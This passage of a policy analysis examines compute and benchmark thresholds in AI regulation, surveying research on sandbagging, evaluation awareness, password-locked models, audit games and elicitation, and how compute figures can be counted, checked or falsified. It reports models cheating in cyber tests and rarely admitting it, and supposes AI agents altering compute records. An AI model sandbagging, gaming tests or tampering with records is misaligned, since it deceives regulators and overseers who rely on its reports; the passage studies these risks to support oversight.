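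Detecting a test doesn't by itself make a model underperform on purpose. The models that Haroen and colleagues surveyed detected that they were being tested, and some misbehaved anyway, which a careful deceiver would be unlikely to do. But a model already inclined to underperform could use this awareness to do so only during tests.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The models did little better than chance at telling these scenarios from real use. They included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also been building test scenarios from real internal transcripts, although the company admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect.

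Realism probably helps less with capability tests. An evaluator can simulate a day of office work quite convincingly, but a hundred multiple-choice questions about viruses look like an exam however carefully they are worded. Capability tests also have to include the hardest tasks a model might manage, which are rare in ordinary use. The near-chance result from Souly and colleagues is encouraging for tests of conduct, but much less so for a regulator whose trigger depends on a virology score.

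### Looking for signs in the answers

Psychologists sometimes check whether a patient is faking memory loss by asking a series of two-choice questions. A patient who doesn't know the answers should get about half of them right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right probably recognises the right answers and is avoiding them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, instructed three small language models to underperform on ten-option exam questions in four subjects. Each of the 12 combinations of model and subject had 500 questions, so guessing would give a score of about 10%, and very rarely below 6%. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, so none was below chance. Two of the models had mostly ignored the instruction. When Cacioli instead told those two to pick the least likely answer, their scores fell to as little as 2.4%. They could recognise and avoid right answers, but a general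 instruction to underperform didn't lead them to do so.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, by favouring certain answer positions. In Cacioli's follow-up with 2,000 questions, its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose option E about half the time. Reordering the options hardly changed this. The model got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. A tester could have spotted the problem by counting how often it chose each letter. The other two models again largely ignored the instruction, so the clear signal comes from one small model. Cacioli warns that a more sophisticated model could choose its wrong answers by content and leave no such pattern.

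A model trying to stay under a regulatory line does not need to score below chance. In the biology example, it could score 59, an ordinary result, and stay under the line.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. A model that fails only on selected material produces an odd pattern of answers, like a student who misses easy questions but solves hard ones. Checking for such patterns caught selective sandbagging but largely missed uniform sandbagging, because a model that does somewhat worse on everything looks like a weaker model. Comparing the model's estimated ability with a baseline from when it was not sandbagging does reveal the uniform kind, but a regulator examining a new model may have no such baseline. The cutoff for the pattern check allowed a 10% false-positive rate, so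 a regulator who used it on 30 honest models would wrongly suspect about three.

The same statistics may be more useful for checking on developers. Comparing a model's answers to 500 selected questions with stored reference answers identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A regulator could use this comparison to confirm that the model a company sells is the one it submitted for testing.

Testers can also compare a model's answers to the same sort of question with and without the warning label, which is how Haroen and colleagues could see Kimi's underperformance. Training the model to believe the label made the difference much larger, which suggests a way to expose underperformance in a model that is wary of trusting such labels. They stress that finding no difference wouldn't prove a model honest, since the training may have failed to change its beliefs. The comparison also needs a task that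 looks innocent without its label. Data analysis does, but a question about enhancing a pathogen looks dangerous even without one.

Testers can also read the model's reasoning. In Cacioli's summary, Li and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could sandbag without alerting a monitor of their reasoning 16–36% of the time, by writing false explanations. Asking the model is a weak check too. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models that had cheated said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, and some had written hardly any reasoning about the step where they cheated. AISI doesn't think those models were trying to deceive anyone, and a model that was trying would presumably leave even less evidence.

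### Getting the hidden ability back

Testers with access to a model's internals can add small random changes to its parameters to check for deliberate underperformance. This noise should slightly worsen a model that is performing at its full ability, so if a model improves, something in it was probably holding its performance down. As Cacioli describes, Tice and colleagues (2024) revealed hidden capabilities this way because the noise disrupted the underperformance but left much of the underlying skill intact. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead trained simple detectors on a Llama model's internal activity to pick up evaluation awareness. An outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies can't use either technique.

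Further training on correct answers is a more forceful method. If the model already has the knowledge, a little of this training should bring it out. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that prompting and further training had easily recovered what earlier test models, including password-locked ones, were hiding.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an AISI audit exercise in which a red team trained some models to underperform and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team could not do so reliably. Methods based only on scores failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. Training on correct demonstrations restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

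That last problem matters less for a regulatory trigger, because the regulator only needs to find out whether the model can reach the capability threshold, not prove deceit. If a little training gets it there, a thief who stole the model could do the same training, so the danger is real whether or not the model was hiding anything. An investigator who wants to know whether a developer rigged the test has a harder job, because the reason for the low score then matters.

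Training also has a weakness, because somebody has to supply the correct answers. Finke and colleagues studied a case where the overseer mostly lacks them, using models that searched computer code for security flaws. The original model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, while a weaker model, standing in for a human overseer, found about 8%. The researchers then built a version that reported the easy flaws and left out the hard ones. It resisted repeated questioning and some kinds of further training better than the earlier test models had.

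The researchers don't claim that their model would resist every elicitation method, and a model they deliberately toughened is poor evidence of what models do on their own. The result does suggest that successes with earlier test models overstated how well elicitation works. What those models hid was easy to recover, so recovering it shows little about whether elicitation would work on a stronger model.

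### How far does a low score deserve trust?

Someone could accept all this and still think that undetected sandbagging is unlikely today if the elicitation is good. The model would have to recognise the test, underperform consistently under different prompts and tools, keep any sign of this out of its reasoning, and keep underperforming even when trained on the right answers. Haroen and colleagues had to construct their deceptive models because they couldn't find natural ones.

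METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models when it reviewed the company's August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which should worry a regulator. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

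The case for trusting low scores has the same weak point. It depends on today's models not being good enough to deceive careful testers consistently, which is probably true now but will become less likely as models improve. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests directly measuring the relevant abilities, such as noticing a test and controlling what the reasoning reveals, and using the results to decide how far to trust other assessments. This is sensible, but those measurements are also capability tests, so a model could sandbag on them. Mowshowitz argued that a model has an incentive to fail one such test, which assessed whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. Separately, Anthropic had limited confidence in the result because it had elicited the model's abilities poorly.

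Even without sandbagging, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR used extensive non-public data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

How much to trust a low score also depends on the danger in question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should openly state the assumptions behind their evaluations. One is that the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one. A third is that the testers have adequately elicited the model's abilities, which sandbagging can prevent.

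For misuse by criminals, Barnett and Thiergart think the elicitation assumption may be justifiable. The testers only have to get as much out of the model as the criminals could, and a developer can give testers an advantage by letting them fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets monitored access. This reasoning fails if the model cooperates with the criminal but holds back from the tester, as an evaluation-aware model might. Training the model on correct answers partly closes that gap, since it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation the way a prompt does.

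When the concern is that a model could cause harm on its own, testers have no human attackers to use as a standard. They have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that they have. Tests for this danger also tend to involve long, open-ended tasks with no answer key, where training the model on correct answers is hardest.

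A regulator should therefore ask how testers got a low score before relying on it. A low score on biology questions is decent evidence of low ability if testers with full access first fine-tuned the model on correct answers. It is much weaker evidence if they tested the model for only a few days through a chat window. A low score on autonomous research is weaker evidence even when testers have good access.

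Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify their assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would halt if the justifications were inadequate. They believe nobody can yet justify the assumption about autonomous capabilities, so this rule, taken literally, would now stop work on any model whose safety case depends on that assumption.

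## Why can a model not lower its own compute figure, and who still can?

Developers largely settle a model's compute figure before the model exists. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describes a typical schedule. Three to twelve months before training, a company knows roughly how many parameters it wants and how many chips it can get. It settles the model's design and the amount of data one to three months ahead, tests the plan in small runs, and commits the chips in the last two weeks. By then it has a good estimate of the total compute, because it has to work out how long it will need thousands of chips before reserving them. The training run usually takes two to six months.

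A model can't change its training compute once training is over, because the operations have already been performed. It does have a little influence during training. If it learns slowly, the developer may train it for longer, which raises the figure. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones, so shorter attempts use fewer operations. But the figure would still be accurate, because a model that wrote shorter attempts would reduce the compute actually used.

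Developers can also reduce the real figure by training with less compute, but Heim and Koessler argue that, with the same design and training method, this generally makes the model less capable. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful. The remaining way to escape a compute trigger is to report a false figure, and how easy that is depends on how developers work out the figure.

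### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025) lets developers estimate training compute with any method that is accurate enough. An annex to its guidelines describes two common methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, for others to try both.

The design-based method starts with the work needed for one token, which is a word or part of a word. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

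training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. This formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but a more detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% higher.

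The hardware-based method ignores the model's design:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. With round figures of 16,000 chips, 40% utilisation and 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds), the total is again 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

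The utilisation and duration here are illustrative, so the close match isn't strong evidence that the methods agree. But a regulator who knew only the number of chips, their type and the dates of the run could tell that the model was almost certainly over the EU threshold and under California's threshold of 10^26. At 20% utilisation the total would be 1.9 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold. At 100%, which no real run achieves, it would be 9.6 × 10^25, just below California's.

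Honest developers can still get the calculation wrong. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those belong in the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion gives a figure 20 times too high. With the hardware method, the likely mistake is using the chip's speed for the wrong numerical precision. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, so entering the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would roughly halve the figure unless the developer adjusted the utilisation to match.

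Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method is critical, since training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. That seems right for most models, but the method still matters for a model close to the threshold.

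### What belongs in the total

Disagreement about which operations to count can change the figure far more than measurement error can. The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, this covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

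AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move in its practice games took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the practice games would make the compute figure more than 500 times smaller. Erben and colleagues would include them, because the program generated each position from its own current state and the positions would have been much less useful for training a different model.

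They apply the same test to other techniques. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The Commission starts with a broader rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, then lists exceptions.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
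|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if the data could be reused for other models |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the data could be reused |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if that model stays fixed |
| Training several models that the developer then merges | Counts | Counts, with any shared starting model counted once |
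| Training existing models that become parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Counts | Only the largest one counts |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count |

The method of counting compute can decide whether a model is covered. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's approach gives a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend an approach that gives 10^25 FLOP plus the compute used for any further training. They acknowledge that a developer could use their rule to hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence that this would become common.

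The Commission's guidelines also leave a gap for synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that generates 10 trillion tokens of training data uses about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the EU threshold, before any training on the data begins. If the developer makes the data public, the wording of the guidelines allows it to leave all of those operations out of its total, even though publishing the data doesn't make the resulting model weaker. The Commission allows this because such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet.

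Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one, can produce an even bigger gap between the reported figure and the compute that went into the model. A company could spend 10^26 FLOP on the larger model and 5 × 10^24 on the smaller one, and honestly report only 5 × 10^24 for the smaller model.

Experts' views on the definition have also changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute. The study Heim co-wrote with Erben the following year recommends counting later training too. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier, which suggests that any fixed list of what counts will need frequent revision.

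### Checking what a developer declares

A developer can cheat by reporting too low a figure for a known run or by not declaring a run at all. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's rules and the revoked US executive order both relied on developers' own figures. Neither included an independent technical check. The Commission can now demand information and impose fines, but it first needs a reason to doubt what it has received.

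Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a design-based and a hardware-based estimate, so that a false figure in one would contradict the other. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal, and its guidelines accept a single method. Dual reporting would catch careless cheating, but a developer can make two false figures agree. If Meta had wanted to get Llama 3.1 405B under the EU threshold, it could have claimed 3.9 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, which gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 4,000 chips instead of 16,000, which gives 9.6 × 10^24. A third estimate based on electricity use, which Erben and colleagues also suggest, would have made the false figures harder to sustain.

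A small gap between two estimates of a model's training compute does not prove fraud, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. They also recommend averaging the two estimates, but they use the geometric mean in the body of the study and the harmonic mean in its annex. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25, while the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, which is under it. A law that required averaging would therefore have to specify which mean to use.

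**Cloud records.** Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which know how many chips each customer used, for how long, and how they were connected. The companies need this information for billing and can share it without revealing the model's design or training data. Ansari rates such records as usable now. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

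The records are less useful when a developer has several suppliers, because no one supplier's records would necessarily cover a whole training run. Anthropic, for example, has committed $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic, so they aren't entirely disinterested. Google also trains its own models, and for those it is both the developer and the cloud provider.

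Even a complete set of purchase records would give only an upper limit on the compute used to train a particular model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool between training, research and serving customers. An outsider who added up the invoices would know how much capacity Anthropic bought, but not how much went into each model.

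Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud providers' data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their providers for records to prove compliance. This would be useful to honest developers, but dishonest ones could decline to take part.

A regulator could keep a list of large computing clusters and their owners to find undeclared training runs. The revoked US order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Satellite images, building permits and chip sales records can help find unreported clusters.

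*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well this works. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced about 78% of the chips (15.7 million) to the companies that own them. Satellite images can reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

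At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 293 days. A site half that size, which satellites might miss, would take about two months to reach the first and more than a year and a half to reach the second. Registers are therefore better suited to enforcing the American thresholds than the European one. They only show who could have trained a large model, so a regulator would still have to find out what the chips were used for.

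**Whistleblowers.** Employees of developers and cloud providers may know about a false declaration that leaves no obvious trace outside the company. The EU's whistleblower rules already cover breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether AI developers' staff need more protection. This is probably the cheapest check on the list. Whistleblowers could also expose misclassification that cloud records would be unlikely to reveal, such as a successful training run recorded as a failed experiment. This check depends on somebody knowing what happened and being willing to report it.

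A meter built into each chip would depend less on these people. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Ansari considers them weak protection against cheating because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's built-in software. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

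### Inferring compute from test scores

Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, since more compute generally goes with better scores. A regulator could then investigate any model that performed unusually well for its declared compute. The method requires no confidential documents, and in theory it could also reveal undeclared training runs.

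Unfortunately, checking declared compute against benchmark scores makes sandbagging useful again. A developer might use 4 × 10^25 FLOP but declare 9 × 10^24. If the model does its best, its scores will look too high for the declared figure and the regulator will start asking questions. If it underperforms by the right amount, its scores will appear to confirm the false declaration. The developer could arrange this by password-locking the model. The model could also choose to underperform, which would help conceal a false declaration it might know nothing about.

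This is a realistic worry, because the sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's audit exercise imitated weaker models well enough to defeat methods based on scores alone. Erben and colleagues list sandbagging as a weakness of using benchmarks to set thresholds, but they don't mention it when they propose using benchmarks to verify compute, where the same problem applies.

Good scores can mislead a regulator too. A developer with unusually efficient methods will get better results from the same compute, so its accurate compute figure will look suspiciously low for its scores. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to the article, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less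 than 10^26 FLOP, and some used considerably less. A regulator who relied on benchmark scores might have wrongly suspected Anthropic of under-reporting.

Surprisingly good scores are still a sensible reason to investigate. But a regulator shouldn't treat scores that fit the declared compute figure as evidence that the figure is true, because a sandbagging model would produce them too.

### When AI agents run the training

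Compute figures are harder to game than test scores partly because people have kept the records, but that may be changing. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, and automates evaluations at Anthropic. It also wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026.

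If agents like these also kept the compute records, an earlier model with access to the logs could change the figure that the developer reports for its successor. The model in training might even be able to change its own figure, if the developer had already put an early version to work on the later stages of training. This is an inference from how developers produce the figure, not a finding about anything an agent has done.

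If an agent deleted a month of chip use from a company's records, the total would no longer match the suppliers' invoices. Misclassification would be harder to notice. The agent could record a useful run as a failed experiment, describe private synthetic data as public, or move chip-hours from training to customer service. Each of these would lower the reported figure without changing what the company owed its suppliers, and if the company ran all its work on one pool of chips, the new split might look ordinary. The agent might do this without intending to deceive anyone. If it were told to keep regulatory paperwork to a minimum, it might choose the lower number in every doubtful case.

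Whistleblowing would also become less reliable because fewer employees would have seen the original records. Dual reporting would add little if the same agent produced both estimates.

This kind of tampering is still much harder than sandbagging. To falsify a compute figure, an agent needs permission to edit the records and has to keep them consistent with invoices, electricity bills and what engineers remember. A developer can make this harder by storing the raw usage logs where agents can read but not change them, and by having a named employee approve which runs count. Cloud providers could also send their totals directly to the regulator. These precautions are fairly cheap, but they work only if the developer is honest, because a company that wants a lower figure can give the agent whatever access it needs.

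## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

A compute figure that is hard to fake helps a regulator only if the models with high figures are also the dangerous ones. Among models of about the same age, those trained with more compute are more capable on average. But training compute poorly predicts any one skill, such as virology or hacking, and developers need less of it each year to reach the same level of ability.

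### Average scores and single skills

Training compute is most clearly linked to loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower loss. Benchmark scores are closer to what a regulator cares about. Erben and colleagues call the correlation between compute and these scores weak, though it is good enough to predict a model's average over many tasks.

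Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from their models' benchmark scores. To test the method, Epoch took models with known compute and estimated it from the scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 3.0 × 10^24, but for DeepSeek-v2 the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

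A factor of 2.2 is small compared with the differences between models, which span several powers of ten, but it matters for a model near a legal threshold. Epoch also made the test fairly easy by calibrating only on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it didn't apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when they run. So the result holds for models of similar age and type.

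Single tasks are much less predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) compared the scores of a family of models on individual benchmark questions with the compute used to pre-train each model. Scores rose with compute on some questions, fell on others, and had no relation to it on others.

Multiple-choice scores can fall as models grow because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. A larger model might give them 40% and 45%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, which lowers its loss, but it gets the question wrong.

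Averaging over thousands of questions smooths out variation between individual skills, but the dangers these laws address come from specific skills. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if it is mediocre at history and law, and whether it can do so depends heavily on what its developer trained it on. A compute trigger therefore gives a regulator a rough idea of a model's general ability, but much less idea of which dangerous things it can do.

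### How fast the required compute falls

The second problem is algorithmic progress: better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the required compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, which is the EU threshold. The last column of the table below assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed.

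| Yearly fall | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 30-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1,100 |
| 10 times | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | About 100 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 |

Today the same run would take nearly 10,000 chips. In two years, reaching the capability would still take a small data centre at the lowest rate, but at the highest rate somebody could do it in an office, and the run would not appear in any register of computing clusters.

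If the training compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3, 10 or 60 a year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today drops below the EU threshold almost immediately. One that needs 10^26 FLOP today drops below California's threshold just as quickly, but its compute requirement would take longer to fall to 10^25: about 25 months at 3 times a year, 12 months at 10 times and 7 months at 60 times.

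### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The first is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. The second is to assume a formula that links compute, release date and capability, and fit it to the whole set of models. Both methods require a compute figure and a comparable test score for every model, and researchers often lack one or both.

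The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development. Scher used Epoch's compute data for models from 2023 to 2025 and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level on the index, Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. The median estimate was 16-fold a year. An average using weights Scher chose by judgement was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

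The higher number, 60, depends heavily on the trend for models scoring at least 45. The compute required to reach that level appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average falls to about 25. Scher doesn't treat 60 as a forecast and expects about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

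A commenter on Scher's full post objected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove the results because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that claim but still doubted Scher's method. When asked for a forecast, the commenter predicted that the compute needed to score 65 would fall nearly 13-fold within a year, from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the two disagreed much less about the rate than about how to estimate it.

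Two other estimates from 2025 fall in between or near the bottom. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted their own statistical model.

| Estimate | What it mainly covers | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
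| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 times; 10 or 20 by other methods | 2 to 50 across model families, for the figure of 6 |
| MIRI (Scher) | Catching up with earlier models, including some later training | 16 times (median) or 57 times (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80% interval, around Scher's own guess of 20) |
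| Epoch AI newsletter | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, towards the low end of the table.

### Why they disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher separates catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, since others can copy published methods or train on the first model's answers. Progress at the frontier is how much the leading developers' models would improve if their compute stayed the same. A regulator worried that a threshold will miss dangerous models needs the catch-up rate, which is probably the faster of the two.

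The studies also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, so their figure of 3 excludes gains from later stages, where much of the recent effort has gone. None of the estimates fully captures those later stages, because companies publish little about the compute they use for them.

Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient can be absurd when they rest on only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns against reading the difference between the two models as progress. It is more likely that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

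Many of the statistical models assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that because of this assumption, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could therefore come from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between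 model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 in which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

If that is right, the table of falling compute overstates the danger from small runs. The new methods would help a company training with 10^25 FLOP far more than somebody with three chips, so the compute needed for dangerous capability wouldn't fall steadily to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, which leaves five powers of ten to extrapolation. They also didn't test the effect of better data, which is the larger source of recent gains according to Epoch's newsletter.

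A factor of about 10 a year seems a reasonable working figure for catch-up. It is Epoch's best guess and close to what Scher's critic predicted. The figure is too uncertain to support a legal formula that depends on it being 10 rather than 5 or 20. But even at a factor of 3 a year, the bottom of the range, a fixed compute threshold stops corresponding to a fixed capability within a couple of years.

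### Strong models with low figures

Three models with published compute estimates show what this does to actual thresholds. The scores are from the index Scher used.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 to 30 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 50 | Yes | Yes |
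| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 65.9 | No | No |

DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, has the highest score of the three and used the least training compute. It took a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released fourteen months earlier, and less than a hundredth of Grok 3's. If these scores tracked danger, the EU presumption would cover the least dangerous of the three models but not the most dangerous.

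Index scores track dangerous capability only loosely, because the index measures general ability and not skill with weapons. DeepSeek's model may also owe part of its score to longer reasoning when it runs. Still, a compute threshold is supposed to stand for general ability, and here compute ranks the models in the wrong order.

xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok 4 was released in the summer of 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since, but its training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Other developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

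Sam McCandlish said this month that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This supports the same conclusion and is more worrying for California and New York. Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world, but if McCandlish is right, both states' definitions of a frontier model exclude most of the ones it released this year. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it may well cover them.

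### What a training count misses or understates

Better methods explain only part of this. Some of a model's capability comes from sources that use little training compute, or that use compute nobody counts toward the model's total.

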